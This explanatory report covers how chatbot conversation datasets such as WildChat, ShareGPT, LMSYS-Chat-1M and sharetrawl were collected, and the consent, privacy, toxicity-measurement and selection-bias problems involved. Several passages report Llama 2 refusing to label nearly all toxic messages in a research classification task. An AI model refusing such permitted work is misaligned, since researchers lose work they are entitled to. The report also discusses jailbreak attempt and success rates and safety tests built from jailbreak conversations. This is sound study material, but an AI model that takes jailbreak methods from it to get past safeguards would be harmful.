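# Collecting chatbot conversations from users in exchange for free access

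## What is traded when a chatbot is free and the conversations are logged

Every chatbot message costs the host money, and researchers and developers want records of what people type. Since 2023, some research groups, governments and companies have offered an access-for-logs exchange, in which people use a language model for free and agree that the host may record, study and sometimes publish their conversations. The best-known result is the collection described in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The researchers opened two public chat pages in April 2023, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. After a year they had about a million conversations from some 205,000 network addresses, and they put the collection online.

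### From the chat page to the log

A small chat service consists of a web page and a model, which usually runs on another company's computers. When the user presses "send", the page forwards the message to the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The reply comes back the same way. A user message and its reply make up a turn.

The model company charges whoever runs the page by the token, a small piece of text such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 75 English words. Long conversations cost more than their length suggests. The model processes each request separately, so it needs the earlier messages every time, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* confirms that the company bills for them again.

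The cost of free access varies widely by model. In November 2026 OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, listed gpt-6-luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and gpt-6-astra at $10 and $50. A three-turn conversation with 300-token messages and 440-token replies, which is close to the WildChat averages, uses 3,120 input tokens, because earlier text is re-sent with each turn, and 1,320 output tokens. That costs about ten cents on gpt-6-astra and a tenth of a cent on gpt-6-luna, before any discount for repeated text or any charge for hidden reasoning. A million such conversations would cost roughly $97,000 on gpt-6-astra and $970 on gpt-6-luna.

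The owner of the page can keep everything that passes through it. Zhao and colleagues stored the text, the time, the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection and shows its rough location) and details that the browser sends, such as its version and preferred languages. A chat log is a stored conversation, with or without these technical details. The public version of WildChat contains a hashed IP address, a scrambled code that stays the same as long as the address does. Researchers use it as a rough stand-in for one user.

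The company that provides the model may also keep a copy of the conversation. OpenAI saves API responses for 30 days by default, though it does not train on API data without explicit consent. Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular commercial chatbots and watched the network traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company, and three passed readable snippets of the conversation to a Microsoft analytics tool. Free research chatbots are therefore not unusual in logging conversations, but they are unusual in that strangers may later read the logs.

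### Why outsiders want logs and rarely get them

Developers outside the big companies want real conversations to train and test models. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used a million conversations from their own free website for both purposes. For example, they built a safety test from 50 jailbreak conversations, in which users had tried to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse.

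Others want to know what people do with chatbots, including things they would not admit in a survey. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that about a third of the English conversations in WildChat ask for some kind of fiction, much of it erotic. They point out that recent usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, do not mention erotic content. Gupta and colleagues allow that the companies may have counted it under a broader category, but outsiders cannot tell from the reports alone. Harm is even harder to study from outside. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of psychological harm to chatbot users, had to seek self-reported cases through channels that reached few people. It calls on companies to share anonymised records of such cases, including borderline ones.

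Zheng and colleagues wrote that public logs are scarce because few outsiders can afford to host a model, companies hold back their logs for competitive reasons, and users had little incentive to try the weaker models that outsiders could offer. Privacy is another obstacle. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) is based on logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot that could not be published, so it repeats the analysis on WildChat, where others can check it.

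Companies do publish statistics, such as the regularly updated figures on how individuals use ChatGPT in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). Researchers complain that the companies choose what to show. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anthropic went further in 2026 and let three outside groups investigate their own questions using samples of about 250,000 conversations each. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Claude read and sorted the conversations, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. That protects users, but the researchers could not open a conversation to check whether Claude had sorted it correctly. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive.

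### Who pays, who gives and who gains

When a chatbot is free in exchange for logs, the host pays to run the model. Users let the host keep their conversations and get only the chatbot's replies in return. The host gets a dataset, and if it publishes that dataset, so does everyone who downloads it, including companies that train models and people who paid nothing toward running the chatbot.

The value of what the user gives up is harder to estimate, because it depends on what she types afterwards and who reads it. Some of the exposure comes with using any chatbot. *Position* (2025) notes that chatbot conversations lack the legal protection that conversations with a doctor or lawyer have, so they can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If the conversations are published, the user also loses control of them, because nobody can recall the copies strangers have made.

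Other ways of collecting conversations resemble this exchange but differ in timing. In the exchange, users agree to logging before they talk, so they can hold things back or show off, knowing that someone may read what they write. Scraping, for example, automatically copies pages that people have already put online for another purpose. *ShareChat* (2025) collects conversations that users had made public through the sharing functions of chatbot platforms. Those users chose to show a conversation to somebody, but nobody asked them about including it in a dataset.

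In data donation, people share conversations they have already had, with or without payment. A data company paid the participants in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) for their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, and the researchers received copies without direct identifiers. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared a year of ChatGPT conversations.

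Finally, a company may use its own customers' chats by default, under the general terms that come with an account. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) describes why developers are tempted to do this, as they are running short of new text and their customers constantly produce it. Such use becomes an exchange only when the company offers something specific in return, as OpenAI does when it gives free daily tokens to developers who share their traffic.

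### Four tests of consent

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* sets out two data protection principles that help to judge how much a user's click on "agree" means. People must knowingly agree to the collection and use of their data, and the collector must use the data only for the purpose for which it was collected. These principles lead to four practical questions about any collection of chats: was the user informed, was she free to refuse, did anyone ask her about this specific use, and can she withdraw?

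Suppose a student needs help with an essay on how hospitals write to their patients. She finds a free chatbot, clicks "agree" and pastes in a letter that a friend received from his doctor.

If the page had a plain notice that conversations may be published, the user was informed, at least formally. WildChat shows this notice on two successive screens. Gupta and colleagues still wonder how many WildChat users read the agreement or understood its possible consequences, and no one has measured that.

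A user is free to refuse this trade if she has another chatbot or can do without one, but not if her teacher told the class to use this one. This is why European consent law matters for compar:IA, a French government chat service used in schools.

Whether a user was asked about a specific use of her conversations depends on the wording of the request. "Research" might bring to mind a university study of essay writing, but it can also cover literary scholars reading other people's erotica or a company training a product. She might accept one of these uses and object to another.

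Withdrawal is the hardest to provide. The host can delete her conversation from the next release, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the latest version of WildChat leaves out some users who asked for this. The researchers also planned to publish only identification codes and labels, without the text, so that their own data would not undo a removal. But deleting a conversation from a new release does not remove it from older copies that people have saved. And on a service without accounts, the student would first have to find her conversation and convince the host that it was hers.

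When a student shares a friend's letter with the chatbot, the student cannot consent on the friend's behalf, however carefully the host words its agreement. The friend never saw the agreement, had no chance to refuse, and cannot ask for the letter to be removed because he does not know it is there.

The case is plausible. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found WildChat users who revealed details about other people and pasted private emails and text messages word for word. How often this happens is unknown. The researchers had GPT-4 label quoted emails and messages, but dropped the category because fewer than 70% of the labels were correct in a sample they checked by hand. Software that removes names would only partly protect the friend, since a letter without his name may still contain his diagnosis, his age and the date of his operation.

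### How a classifier counts toxic messages

Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they search for harmful material with a toxicity classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to recognize sexual, hateful, harassing or violent text. It scores each message in each category and flags any message whose score passes a chosen threshold. The classifier can flag a novelist's love scene and miss a politely worded request for something dangerous, so "toxic" here means only that a message was flagged.

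The measured share of toxic messages depends heavily on the detection tool. Zhao and colleagues ran two tools over WildChat. Detoxify, a free program, flagged 8.12% of user messages, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%. In total, 10.46% of messages were flagged by at least one tool, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. When Zhao and colleagues looked at examples that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of the flags correct, which suggests that each tool misses many toxic messages. Zheng and colleagues likewise found many potentially harmful conversations that OpenAI's tool had not flagged.

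Zhao and colleagues also had to choose a toxicity threshold. Detoxify scores run from 0 to 1, and they chose 0.1 after some initial trials. A message that scores 0.3 therefore counts as toxic, but it wouldn't if the threshold were 0.5.

Toxicity rates also depend on the unit counted. Some studies count messages (often called "user turns" and "chatbot turns"), while others count a whole conversation as toxic if it contains a single flagged message. The second method gives higher figures. If 5% of messages were flagged at random, about 23% of five-message conversations would contain at least one flag. Real flags cluster in the same conversations, so the gap is smaller but still present. Gupta and colleagues report that 17% of conversations in the English part of WildChat carry the toxic label. LMSYS-Chat-1M shows the same effect with OpenAI's tool alone. Zheng and colleagues found flags in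 5.4% of conversations, while Zhao and colleagues, using a sample of 1,000 examples, found them in 3.08% of user messages and 4.12% of replies. A comparison between two datasets means little unless the tool, the threshold and the unit are the same.

### Who turns up

Even a perfect count describes only the people who took part. Selection bias is the distortion that arises because they differ from those who did not. A free chatbot that requires no account, a website for comparing models and a paid panel will each attract different people, and the same person may bring different requests to each.

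Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, measured how far such collections differ. They took English conversations from seven datasets, kept only the user's words, deleted telltale marks such as the placeholders for removed names, and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each conversation came from. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for blind guessing. Differences in subject matter explain little of this. When Suh and Chang compared datasets in pairs and matched them on topic, task, kind of follow-up and length, accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. The test cannot separate the effect of who took part from that of the year, the model on offer or the way the collectors filtered the text, but all of these make it harder to generalise from one dataset to chatbot users at large.

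Anthropic's outside researchers could not test their questions on private Claude conversations, so they first tried them on WildChat, where they could read the text and check the answers. WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that Anthropic discarded all the results for one question in the Oxford group's study because it strongly suspected faulty wording.

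## ShareGPT: conversations shared by users and then scraped

ShareGPT was a website where people could share their ChatGPT conversations. They already had access to ChatGPT, so all they got for submitting a conversation was a link to it. Research groups later copied the conversations in bulk and trained new chatbots on them. Unlike people who trade their conversations for free chatbot access, ShareGPT users had not agreed to any research when they published theirs.

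### A button, a link and an open list

When ChatGPT was new, people shared their conversations as screenshots. On 5 December 2022, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston introduced ShareGPT, a Chrome extension that made sharing easier by turning a conversation into a web link. According to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, people used it more than 4,500 times within a few days.

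According to a copy of the project's documentation on the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, when the user pressed the button, the extension read the ChatGPT page, labelled each message "human" or "gpt", added a thumbnail of the user's profile picture and sent everything to ShareGPT's database. The database returned an ID that became part of the link. Visitors could also browse conversations on a public "Explore" page and comment on them.

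ShareGPT also had an API that let other programs list the conversations, 50 at a time, sorted by date or number of views. Each entry contained the code, the profile picture and the user's first message, which served as the title. A program could list 70,000 conversations in 1,400 requests and then fetch them one by one.

### How the conversations became training data

The best-known chatbot trained on these conversations is Vicuna, which researchers from several universities announced on 30 March 2023. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the researchers took about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT through public APIs. They converted the web-page code into simple formatted text, removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations, and cut long ones into pieces the model could process.

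They then fine-tuned LLaMA, a language model from Meta, by training it further on this smaller set of examples. The training corrected only the model's predictions of ChatGPT's replies, so Vicuna learned to answer like ChatGPT rather than write like ChatGPT's users, though a reply can repeat personal details from the question. Training the larger version cost about $300. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 92% of ChatGPT's total on 80 test questions, in an evaluation that LMSYS itself called "fun and non-scientific".

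A group at Berkeley did much the same at about the same time in *Koala* (Geng, Gudibande and colleagues, 2023). They started with about 60,000 ShareGPT conversations and kept some 30,000 after removing duplicates and those not in English. They trained one model only on ChatGPT material, from ShareGPT and one other collection, and a second on the same material plus several public datasets. The second model did slightly worse.

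Zheng and colleagues counted ShareGPT among the best datasets for this kind of training, but their own experiment suggests that conversations collected with permission would have worked nearly as well. They fine-tuned a model on 45,000 conversations from their free website, whose terms of use allowed them to release the data. The model scored 6.03 out of 10 on a common test of chatbot answers after training on less than a tenth as much text as a comparable version of Vicuna, which scored 6.17. But the website's default model was Vicuna, which had been trained on the scraped conversations, so those conversations had helped the website attract its own.

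LMSYS treated a share link as permission to train a model, but it did not republish the ShareGPT conversations and had no plan to release its copy. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes a copy that someone else published on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and models, and attributes the scraping to an anonymous user of the forum 4chan. That copy grew from about 52,000 conversations to 90,000. The uploader declared the text free of all rights and reasoned that it should contain little personal information because ChatGPT warns people not to enter any. This argument is weak because people may ignore the warning. Some WildChat users pasted in private emails even after agreeing that their conversations could be published.

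By November 2023, ShareGPT's developers had switched off the list that made bulk copying easy, citing "excess traffic". Mass downloading would cause such traffic, but their notice did not mention scraping or user privacy. They stopped maintaining the project and ended API access in 2024, according to a later version of the documentation at Ecosyste.ms.

By then, copies of the conversations were circulating independently. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with a ShareGPT copy containing 94,145 conversations. These averaged 3.51 turns, and 92% of the turns were in English. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged few messages as toxic, including 0.16% of those from users. Suh and Chang were still using a copy in 2026.

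The best-known dispute over ShareGPT concerned OpenAI's rights. In the spring of 2023, The Information reported that Google researcher Jacob Devlin had warned managers that the team behind Bard, the company's chatbot, seemed to rely heavily on ShareGPT. According to 9to5Google, other employees thought this broke OpenAI's terms, which forbade using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models. Google denied training Bard on ShareGPT or ChatGPT data. BGR reported that when a journalist asked whether Google had ever done so, a spokesman only referred to that denial.

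### What ShareGPT's users agreed to

ShareGPT's users were clearly free to refuse, which is one of the four tests of consent. They didn't need the site to use ChatGPT, and they could share a conversation by sending a screenshot instead.

It is less clear how well users were informed. Eccleston's *ShareGPT* page in the Chrome Web Store offered "permanent links to ChatGPT conversations with your friends". A user who looked around the website would have found the Explore page and realised that strangers could read shared conversations. Neither the store page nor the project's documentation mentioned model training.

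Nobody asked users about that specific use. On the store page, last updated in June 2023, Eccleston declared that he would not use or transfer their data for purposes unrelated to the extension's main function. The declaration did not bind people who downloaded conversations through the API, but a user who read it would hardly have expected her conversation to be used to train a competitor to ChatGPT.

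It was almost impossible for users to withdraw a conversation after it had been scraped. Deleting it from the website would not have removed it from the copies, and the Hugging Face card lists no curators who could take a complaint. The student who pasted in a letter her friend had received from his doctor could have published it with one click, and neither of them would have known whom to ask to remove it.

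### Whether publishing implies permission

Some researchers answer that users give permission by publishing their conversations. *ShareChat* stresses that users "voluntarily generated and shared" the links in its collection, that the researchers bypassed no login, and that a university ethics board approved the work. Journalists quote public posts without asking each writer, and there seems to be little reason to treat chatbot conversations differently. Shared conversations also have a scientific advantage, since someone who decides to share one afterwards probably typed it without a researcher in mind.

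The argument works well for a user who posts a conversation on a public forum, but badly for one who sends a link to a single friend. In both cases anyone with the link can open it, and a collector's software cannot detect which audience the user intended.

People can easily publish a conversation more widely than they mean to, as happened with ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT had its own share button by then. After creating a link, the user saw an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with smaller type explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. At the end of July, the magazine Fast Company reported that Google listed nearly 4,500 such conversations. OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", according to PC Gamer, but withdrew the feature a day after the report. Its head of security said the feature had created "too many opportunities for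 folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to", in a statement quoted by Search Engine Land.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explained why people might misread such a plain label in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*. He pointed out that users had to know what a search index is and that a link can be impossible to guess yet open to everyone who has it. Since hardly anyone wants a private chat to appear in Google, a user could also reasonably conclude that the box must mean something else. PC Gamer suggested that a user might think a friend could not open the link unless the box was ticked.

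There were far more than 4,500 conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a set that a researcher had scraped, which included apparent non-disclosure agreements, relationship troubles and many requests for LinkedIn posts. OpenAI worked to have the pages removed from search results. More than 100,000 shared chats were still in the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The archive said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them, but OpenAI had not made one.

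Other companies had similar problems. Willison (2023) noted in *Google was accidentally leaking its Bard AI chats into public search results* that Google had left off its shared Bard pages a setting that tells search engines to skip them. In August 2025, conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also appeared in Google search results. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok's share button didn't warn users this could happen. Meta's AI app had a button for posting a conversation to a public feed, and Willison thought anyone could understand its wording. People still posted humiliating secrets there, which suggests that a better label would solve only part of the problem.

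Nobody has counted how many of these users made a mistake, and some surely wanted an audience. But if people can tick a box about web searches without meaning to reach strangers, a click on "share" alone is poor evidence that a user wanted strangers to read the conversation.

People who knowingly publish something may still object to how it is used. In November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a librarian at Hugging Face, uploaded a million public posts from the social network Bluesky for machine learning research. He took them down and apologised a day later, after a backlash, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The complaints show that some people, though not necessarily most Bluesky users, see a difference between letting anyone read a post and letting anyone put it in a training set.

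Counting topics in conversations that people posted on a forum needs little further permission. Republishing the full text is harder to defend, because the copy remains if the user deletes the original. It is hardest to defend when the user sent the link to one person and a collector found it another way.

### How collectors find share links now

Collectors no longer depend on a single website, because the big chatbots now have share buttons. Each platform's share links begin with the same address and end in a code. *ShareChat* searched the Internet Archive for such links, opened each page with an automated browser and saved the text. It gathered 142,808 conversations from five platforms, dated April 2023 to October 2025, including 102,740 from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude. Before release, it used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details.

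The ChatGPT conversations in *ShareChat* run up to August 2025, when reporters found more than 100,000 shared ChatGPT chats in the same archive. The two sets probably overlap a good deal, so *ShareChat* may well contain conversations that users published by accident.

A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, adds conversations every week. On 9 September 2026 it held 244,484 from nine platforms, including 114,198 from ChatGPT and 80,297 from Grok. About 31% of the links came from *ShareChat*'s list. The maintainers started the project because other public collections lag six to twelve months behind current use and often leave out harmful text, which safety researchers need.

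The maintainers look for links in web archives, public code, Bluesky, Reddit and other forums, and public articles on the Chinese app WeChat. They also search the records of services that check web addresses for security threats. Security software can send a link to such a service automatically, so a conversation might reach the collection even if its author only emailed the link to a colleague. The maintainers record where they found the link for many conversations, which would let researchers leave out the doubtful ones.

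*sharetrawl* is a gated dataset whose maintainers approve each applicant by hand. Applicants must promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on, and to delete any conversation the maintainers later withdraw.

Anyone who appears in a conversation can ask for its removal, including the friend whose letter the student pasted in. To do so, they post the conversation's share link on the dataset's discussion page. At the next weekly update, the maintainers delete the conversation and erase the dataset's earlier versions so that nobody can recover it from the history. They also publish a list of scrambled links so that people can check, without downloading anything, whether their conversation was ever included.

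This is a much better procedure than ShareGPT's users had, but it only helps people who know that the dataset exists and still have the link, which they must post on a discussion page to get the conversation removed. The maintainers also can't check that everyone who downloaded the conversation has deleted it.

### Flagged conversations and flagged messages

The maintainers of *sharetrawl* used language models to check nearly all the conversations for harmful content. A cheaper model first screened out those that looked harmless. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, then scored the rest from 0 to 100. Scores of 50 or more counted as flagged, which gave 14,998 flagged conversations, or 6.15%. To see what the cheaper model had missed, the maintainers gave the stronger one 2,000 of the conversations it had screened out, and the stronger model flagged one. This check compared the models only with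 each other, so it doesn't show whether a human reader would agree with them.

The share of conversations flagged was 4.13% for ChatGPT and 10.37% for Grok. Grok accounts for a third of all conversations but more than half of the flagged ones, and without it the overall rate would be about 4.1%. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many Grok links the maintainers find.

It is tempting to set 6.15% beside the 6.05% of user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat. The figures are close, but the first counts whole conversations and the second single messages. Counts from the same collection show how much that matters here:

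| Collection | Method | Unit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ShareChat* | OpenAI's moderation tool | user messages | 2.9% |
| *ShareChat* | OpenAI's moderation tool | conversations | 9.4% |
| *sharetrawl* | two language models in sequence | messages | 2.98% |
| *sharetrawl* | two language models in sequence | conversations | 6.15% |

The categories differ too. Of the conversations that *sharetrawl*'s models flagged, 84% were labeled "misinformation" and only 13% "sexual". OpenAI's tool has no category for false claims.

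This may explain why Grok stands out in *sharetrawl* but hardly at all in *ShareChat*, where OpenAI's tool flagged 11.0% of Grok conversations and 10.2% of ChatGPT conversations. Both results could be right if Grok's shared conversations contain more dubious claims about the news but not much more abuse.

### What people choose to share

ShareGPT invited people to "share your wildest ChatGPT conversations", and few would share a routine request to reword an email. *sharetrawl* warns that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". Shared conversations also tend to be longer, averaging 4.62 turns in *ShareChat* compared with 2.54 in WildChat.

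People also hold back conversations that would embarrass them. OpenAI's moderation tool flags user messages in the *ShareChat* dataset at less than half the rate it does in WildChat. *ShareChat* attributes this to users choosing what they consider fit to show. Users may still post an outrageous conversation if it makes the chatbot look bad rather than them. Sharing can therefore raise or lower the amount of harmful material, depending on whom the user wants to impress or amuse.

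The same selection affects any measure of chatbot performance based on shared conversations. *ShareChat* used a language model to judge whether each request in a conversation received a complete answer. It judged that 88% did with Claude, 83% with ChatGPT and 67% with Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. People have little reason to share a dull, useless answer, so the rates in everyday use may well be lower.

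Collectors then find only some of the shared conversations, and which ones they find depends on how they search. Searching public code, for example, turns up links that programmers saved but usually misses links sent in private messages.

Even two collections of shared conversations can differ sharply. Suh and Chang used a classifier to tell ShareGPT from *ShareChat*, and it was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two releases of WildChat, the figure was only 62.8%. The people who installed a browser extension in ChatGPT's first months probably differed from those who later used a built-in share button, and the chatbots had changed too.

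## LMSYS-Chat-1M: consent through a website's terms of use

The researchers who trained Vicuna on ShareGPT conversations also ran a free website where people could try it. Unlike ShareGPT's scrapers, they got permission first, by requiring users to accept terms of use that let the researchers publish the conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations held on this site from April to August 2023.

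LMSYS, the group behind the site, began that year as a collaboration between five universities, including UC Berkeley and Stanford. The site offered 25 models. Some were open models that ran on LMSYS's own processors, and others were commercial, such as GPT-4 and Claude. Users could talk to one model, compare two they chose, or start a "battle" between two anonymous models that the site picked at random. They could vote for the better answer, and LMSYS turned the votes into a public ranking, which Zheng and colleagues updated regularly to keep people interested. The site was free, did not pay users and required no account.

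The million conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, or just under five per address, and were in more than 150 languages. They averaged two turns each. Almost half were with the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, the site's default model.

### One agreement for everything

Zheng and colleagues treat acceptance of the terms as the user's consent to publication. They describe no further step.

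LMSYS published the site's code, which the French government service compar:IA later built on, and the code includes a short version of the terms. In a copy from after the dataset's release, LMSYS warned users that the service was a research preview and might produce offensive text, and forbade them to use it for illegal, harmful, violent, racist or sexual purposes. LMSYS also told them that it collected "user dialogue data" and could distribute it under a Creative Commons Attribution licence or a similar one. The wording may have been different in the summer of 2023.

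These terms are only a few lines long, so users had a better chance of reading them than most such documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* cites research showing that consumers rarely read privacy policies and would need hundreds of hours to read them all. But users also had to know that the licence lets anyone copy, adapt and even sell the material as long as they credit the source. In the terms, the host only reserved the right to distribute conversations and did not say that it would.

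The notice's position may also have mattered. In the later code, the notice appears below the chat window and settings, just above the sponsors' logos. The code also refers to a routine that, judging by its name, displayed the terms when the page loaded.

The short terms do not mention that the code saves each conversation with the time and the user's IP address. They also do not explain how to have a conversation removed.

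LMSYS could have asked for permission to publish separately, for example at the end of each conversation, and let people keep using the chatbot whatever they answered. The student with her friend's medical letter would then have made her decision knowing that the conversation included the letter. Under the actual terms, she had to decide before typing anything, and she could refuse publication only by not using the site.

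If LMSYS had asked for consent separately from its terms of use, it would have lost some conversations, probably not at random. People who had written erotica or asked for advice about a divorce would presumably have refused more often, and safety researchers would have lost some of the material they most want to see. That is a reason to use a single agreement. But a single agreement also loses people, since some will read the terms and leave and others will stay but hold back, whereas a separate question would at least let the host count the refusals.

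### What LMSYS removed and what it kept

Zheng and colleagues tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, though they do not explain how they identified those conversations. They also left out IP addresses and timestamps. Each published entry consists of a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, the language and the results from OpenAI's moderation tool.

LMSYS had been less cautious in July 2023, when it published a first batch of 33,000 conversations with users' votes. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) lists a time and an anonymised user ID for each conversation. A stranger can use such an ID to piece together everything one person asked. LMSYS-Chat-1M leaves the IDs out, but without them nobody outside LMSYS can tell whether a thousand similar conversations came from a thousand people or from one. Withdrawal is also harder, because a user who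 wants her conversation deleted must search a million entries for her own words.

Placeholders also protect names in the published text. Suh and Chang found them in 28.2% of the English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but found privacy placeholders in only about 1% of conversations in two releases of WildChat. Someone evidently replaced the names before release, although Zheng and colleagues describe their text as raw and unprocessed. More than a quarter of the conversations are unlikely to have named private individuals, so the software probably masked celebrities and fictional characters as well.

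LMSYS kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them. With the July batch, it warned people not to train chatbots on the data without filtering it, and made them responsible for using it lawfully.

OpenAI's tool flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the million conversations. It found sexual content in 33,968 of them, harassment in 21,167, violence in 9,499, hate in 3,591 and self-harm in 863. These figures add up to more than 54,427 because a conversation can fall into several categories. Many users broke the website's terms if those terms already banned sexual use in the summer of 2023.

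The true number is probably higher. Zheng and colleagues picked 110 messages that an earlier version of OpenAI's tool had passed, most of them toxic, and labelled them by hand. They then tested the newer version and several language models on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed messages and false alarms. The newer version scored 0.36 and GPT-4 scored 0.71. The test put the tool at a disadvantage because most of the messages were ones its predecessor had wrongly passed, but it shows that the tool overlooked material that GPT-4 could recognise. Llama 2, Meta's chatbot, scored zero because it refused to label nearly all of the messages.

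Zheng and colleagues trained a small version of Vicuna as a filter, using several thousand messages that the tool had flagged and some ordinary ones. The filter scored 0.65, or 0.70 when its instructions included a worked example. A research group could run such a filter on its own computers, without sending users' messages to OpenAI.

### Why the logs differ from model to model

Everyone on the site used the same pages under the same terms, but the conversations differed greatly from one model to another. Zheng and colleagues counted how many conversations with each of seven models contained a flagged message from the user or a flagged reply. The percentages follow from their counts:

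| Model | Conversations | With a flagged user message | With a flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 15,925 (3.2%) | 13,463 (2.7%) |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 3,043 (4.9%) | 2,112 (3.4%) |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 7,083 (22.8%) | 6,721 (21.6%) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 831 (2.8%) | 53 (0.2%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 175 (2.3%) | 94 (1.2%) |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 368 (5.0%) | 109 (1.5%) |
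| Claude-2 | 2,241 | 78 (3.5%) | 18 (0.8%) |

Users sent flagged messages in more than a fifth of conversations with Vicuna-33B, the larger version of Vicuna, but in only one in 36 with Llama 2. Zheng and colleagues call a flagged user message a jailbreak "attempt" and a flagged reply a "success". These names are too strong, because someone who asks for a love scene from a model that readily writes them isn't necessarily trying to trick it.

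The models differed in what they would write. The safety test built from 50 jailbreak conversations gave every model the same prompts, so users' choices could not affect the comparison. OpenAI's tool flagged 16% of Llama 2's replies, 34% of GPT-4's and 66% of those from a version of Vicuna-13B.

People who wanted sexual or violent text therefore had a reason to choose a permissive model, and the site let them do so. Vicuna-33B's figures fit this explanation, since 6,279 of its 6,721 conversations with flagged replies fell into the sexual category.

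But permissiveness alone does not explain the table. Vicuna-13B was also permissive, yet its share of conversations with flagged user messages was only a seventh of Vicuna-33B's. The most likely reason is that Vicuna-13B was the default, so it also received users who came to ask about something else and never changed the model. Outside battles, users had to choose Vicuna-33B deliberately. GPT-4 refused far more often than Vicuna-13B but still had a larger share of flagged messages, perhaps because people enjoyed testing the most famous model.

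There are several other possible explanations. Users tend to continue when a model complies with their requests, and each further message could be flagged. If the model refuses, they may give up or rephrase the request more innocently. A few enthusiasts could also account for many of Vicuna-33B's 7,083 conversations, since Zheng and colleagues did not remove duplicate or similar prompts from these counts. The site also did not offer all the models for the same period; it added Llama 2 and Claude 2 only in mid-July.

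The site's filtering may have affected the figures. In the later copy of the code, a filter checks each message together with the name of the selected model. If the filter blocks a message, it replaces it with a standard notice and writes the original to a server log along with the user's IP address. If LMSYS used such a filter in 2023 and applied it more strictly to some models, the published conversations with those models would contain fewer flagged messages even if people behaved the same way with every model.

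Comparing battles with conversations in which users chose the model could help separate some of these explanations, but Zheng and colleagues pooled all three modes, and the published entries do not record which one a conversation came from. In battles, the site picked both models at random and hid their names, so a user's opening message could not depend on which models would answer. If users sent flagged opening messages equally often to every model in battles, but far more often to Vicuna-33B when they could choose, that would be strong evidence that they sought it out.

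### Signs of scripts

A free site without accounts also attracts automated use. Someone with a thousand texts to summarise can write a script that submits them one after another, avoiding the fee a model company would charge. This API-like use leaves many near-identical requests in the logs.

To study what people asked about, Zheng and colleagues took 100,000 English conversations, dropped very short and very long messages, and used software to sort the rest into 20 groups by similarity of meaning. Five groups concerned programming and three concerned unsafe topics. At least two groups contained many messages built on the same template, and the researchers suspected these messages came from scripts. Suh and Chang also found the phrase "[your answer]", which looks like part of a template, in 1.1% of the conversations they examined.

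LMSYS left these messages in to show the site's traffic as it was, so a count of topics may reflect one programmer's project. Scripts can also distort the toxicity figures. If a few people sent tens of thousands of harmless requests to the default model, Vicuna-13B, they would have lowered its toxicity percentage even if everyone else used it the same way as before.

Even the human users were unusual. Zheng and colleagues think most of them were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

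Such differences can affect later research, including whether a developer comparing two chatbots finds a clear winner. Suh and Chang trained simulated users on several collections and had them bring the same 100 maths problems to two chatbots. The larger chatbot's success rate was 10.4 percentage points higher than the smaller one's when the simulated users had learned from ShareGPT, but the gap was 0.6 points, well within the margin of error, when they had learned from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

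### What the conversations were worth

Users gave LMSYS their questions and, if they wished, their votes. Companies pay a lot for such votes. When LMSYS published its first batch, it cited an estimate that Meta had spent about $8 million on human preference data for Llama 2.

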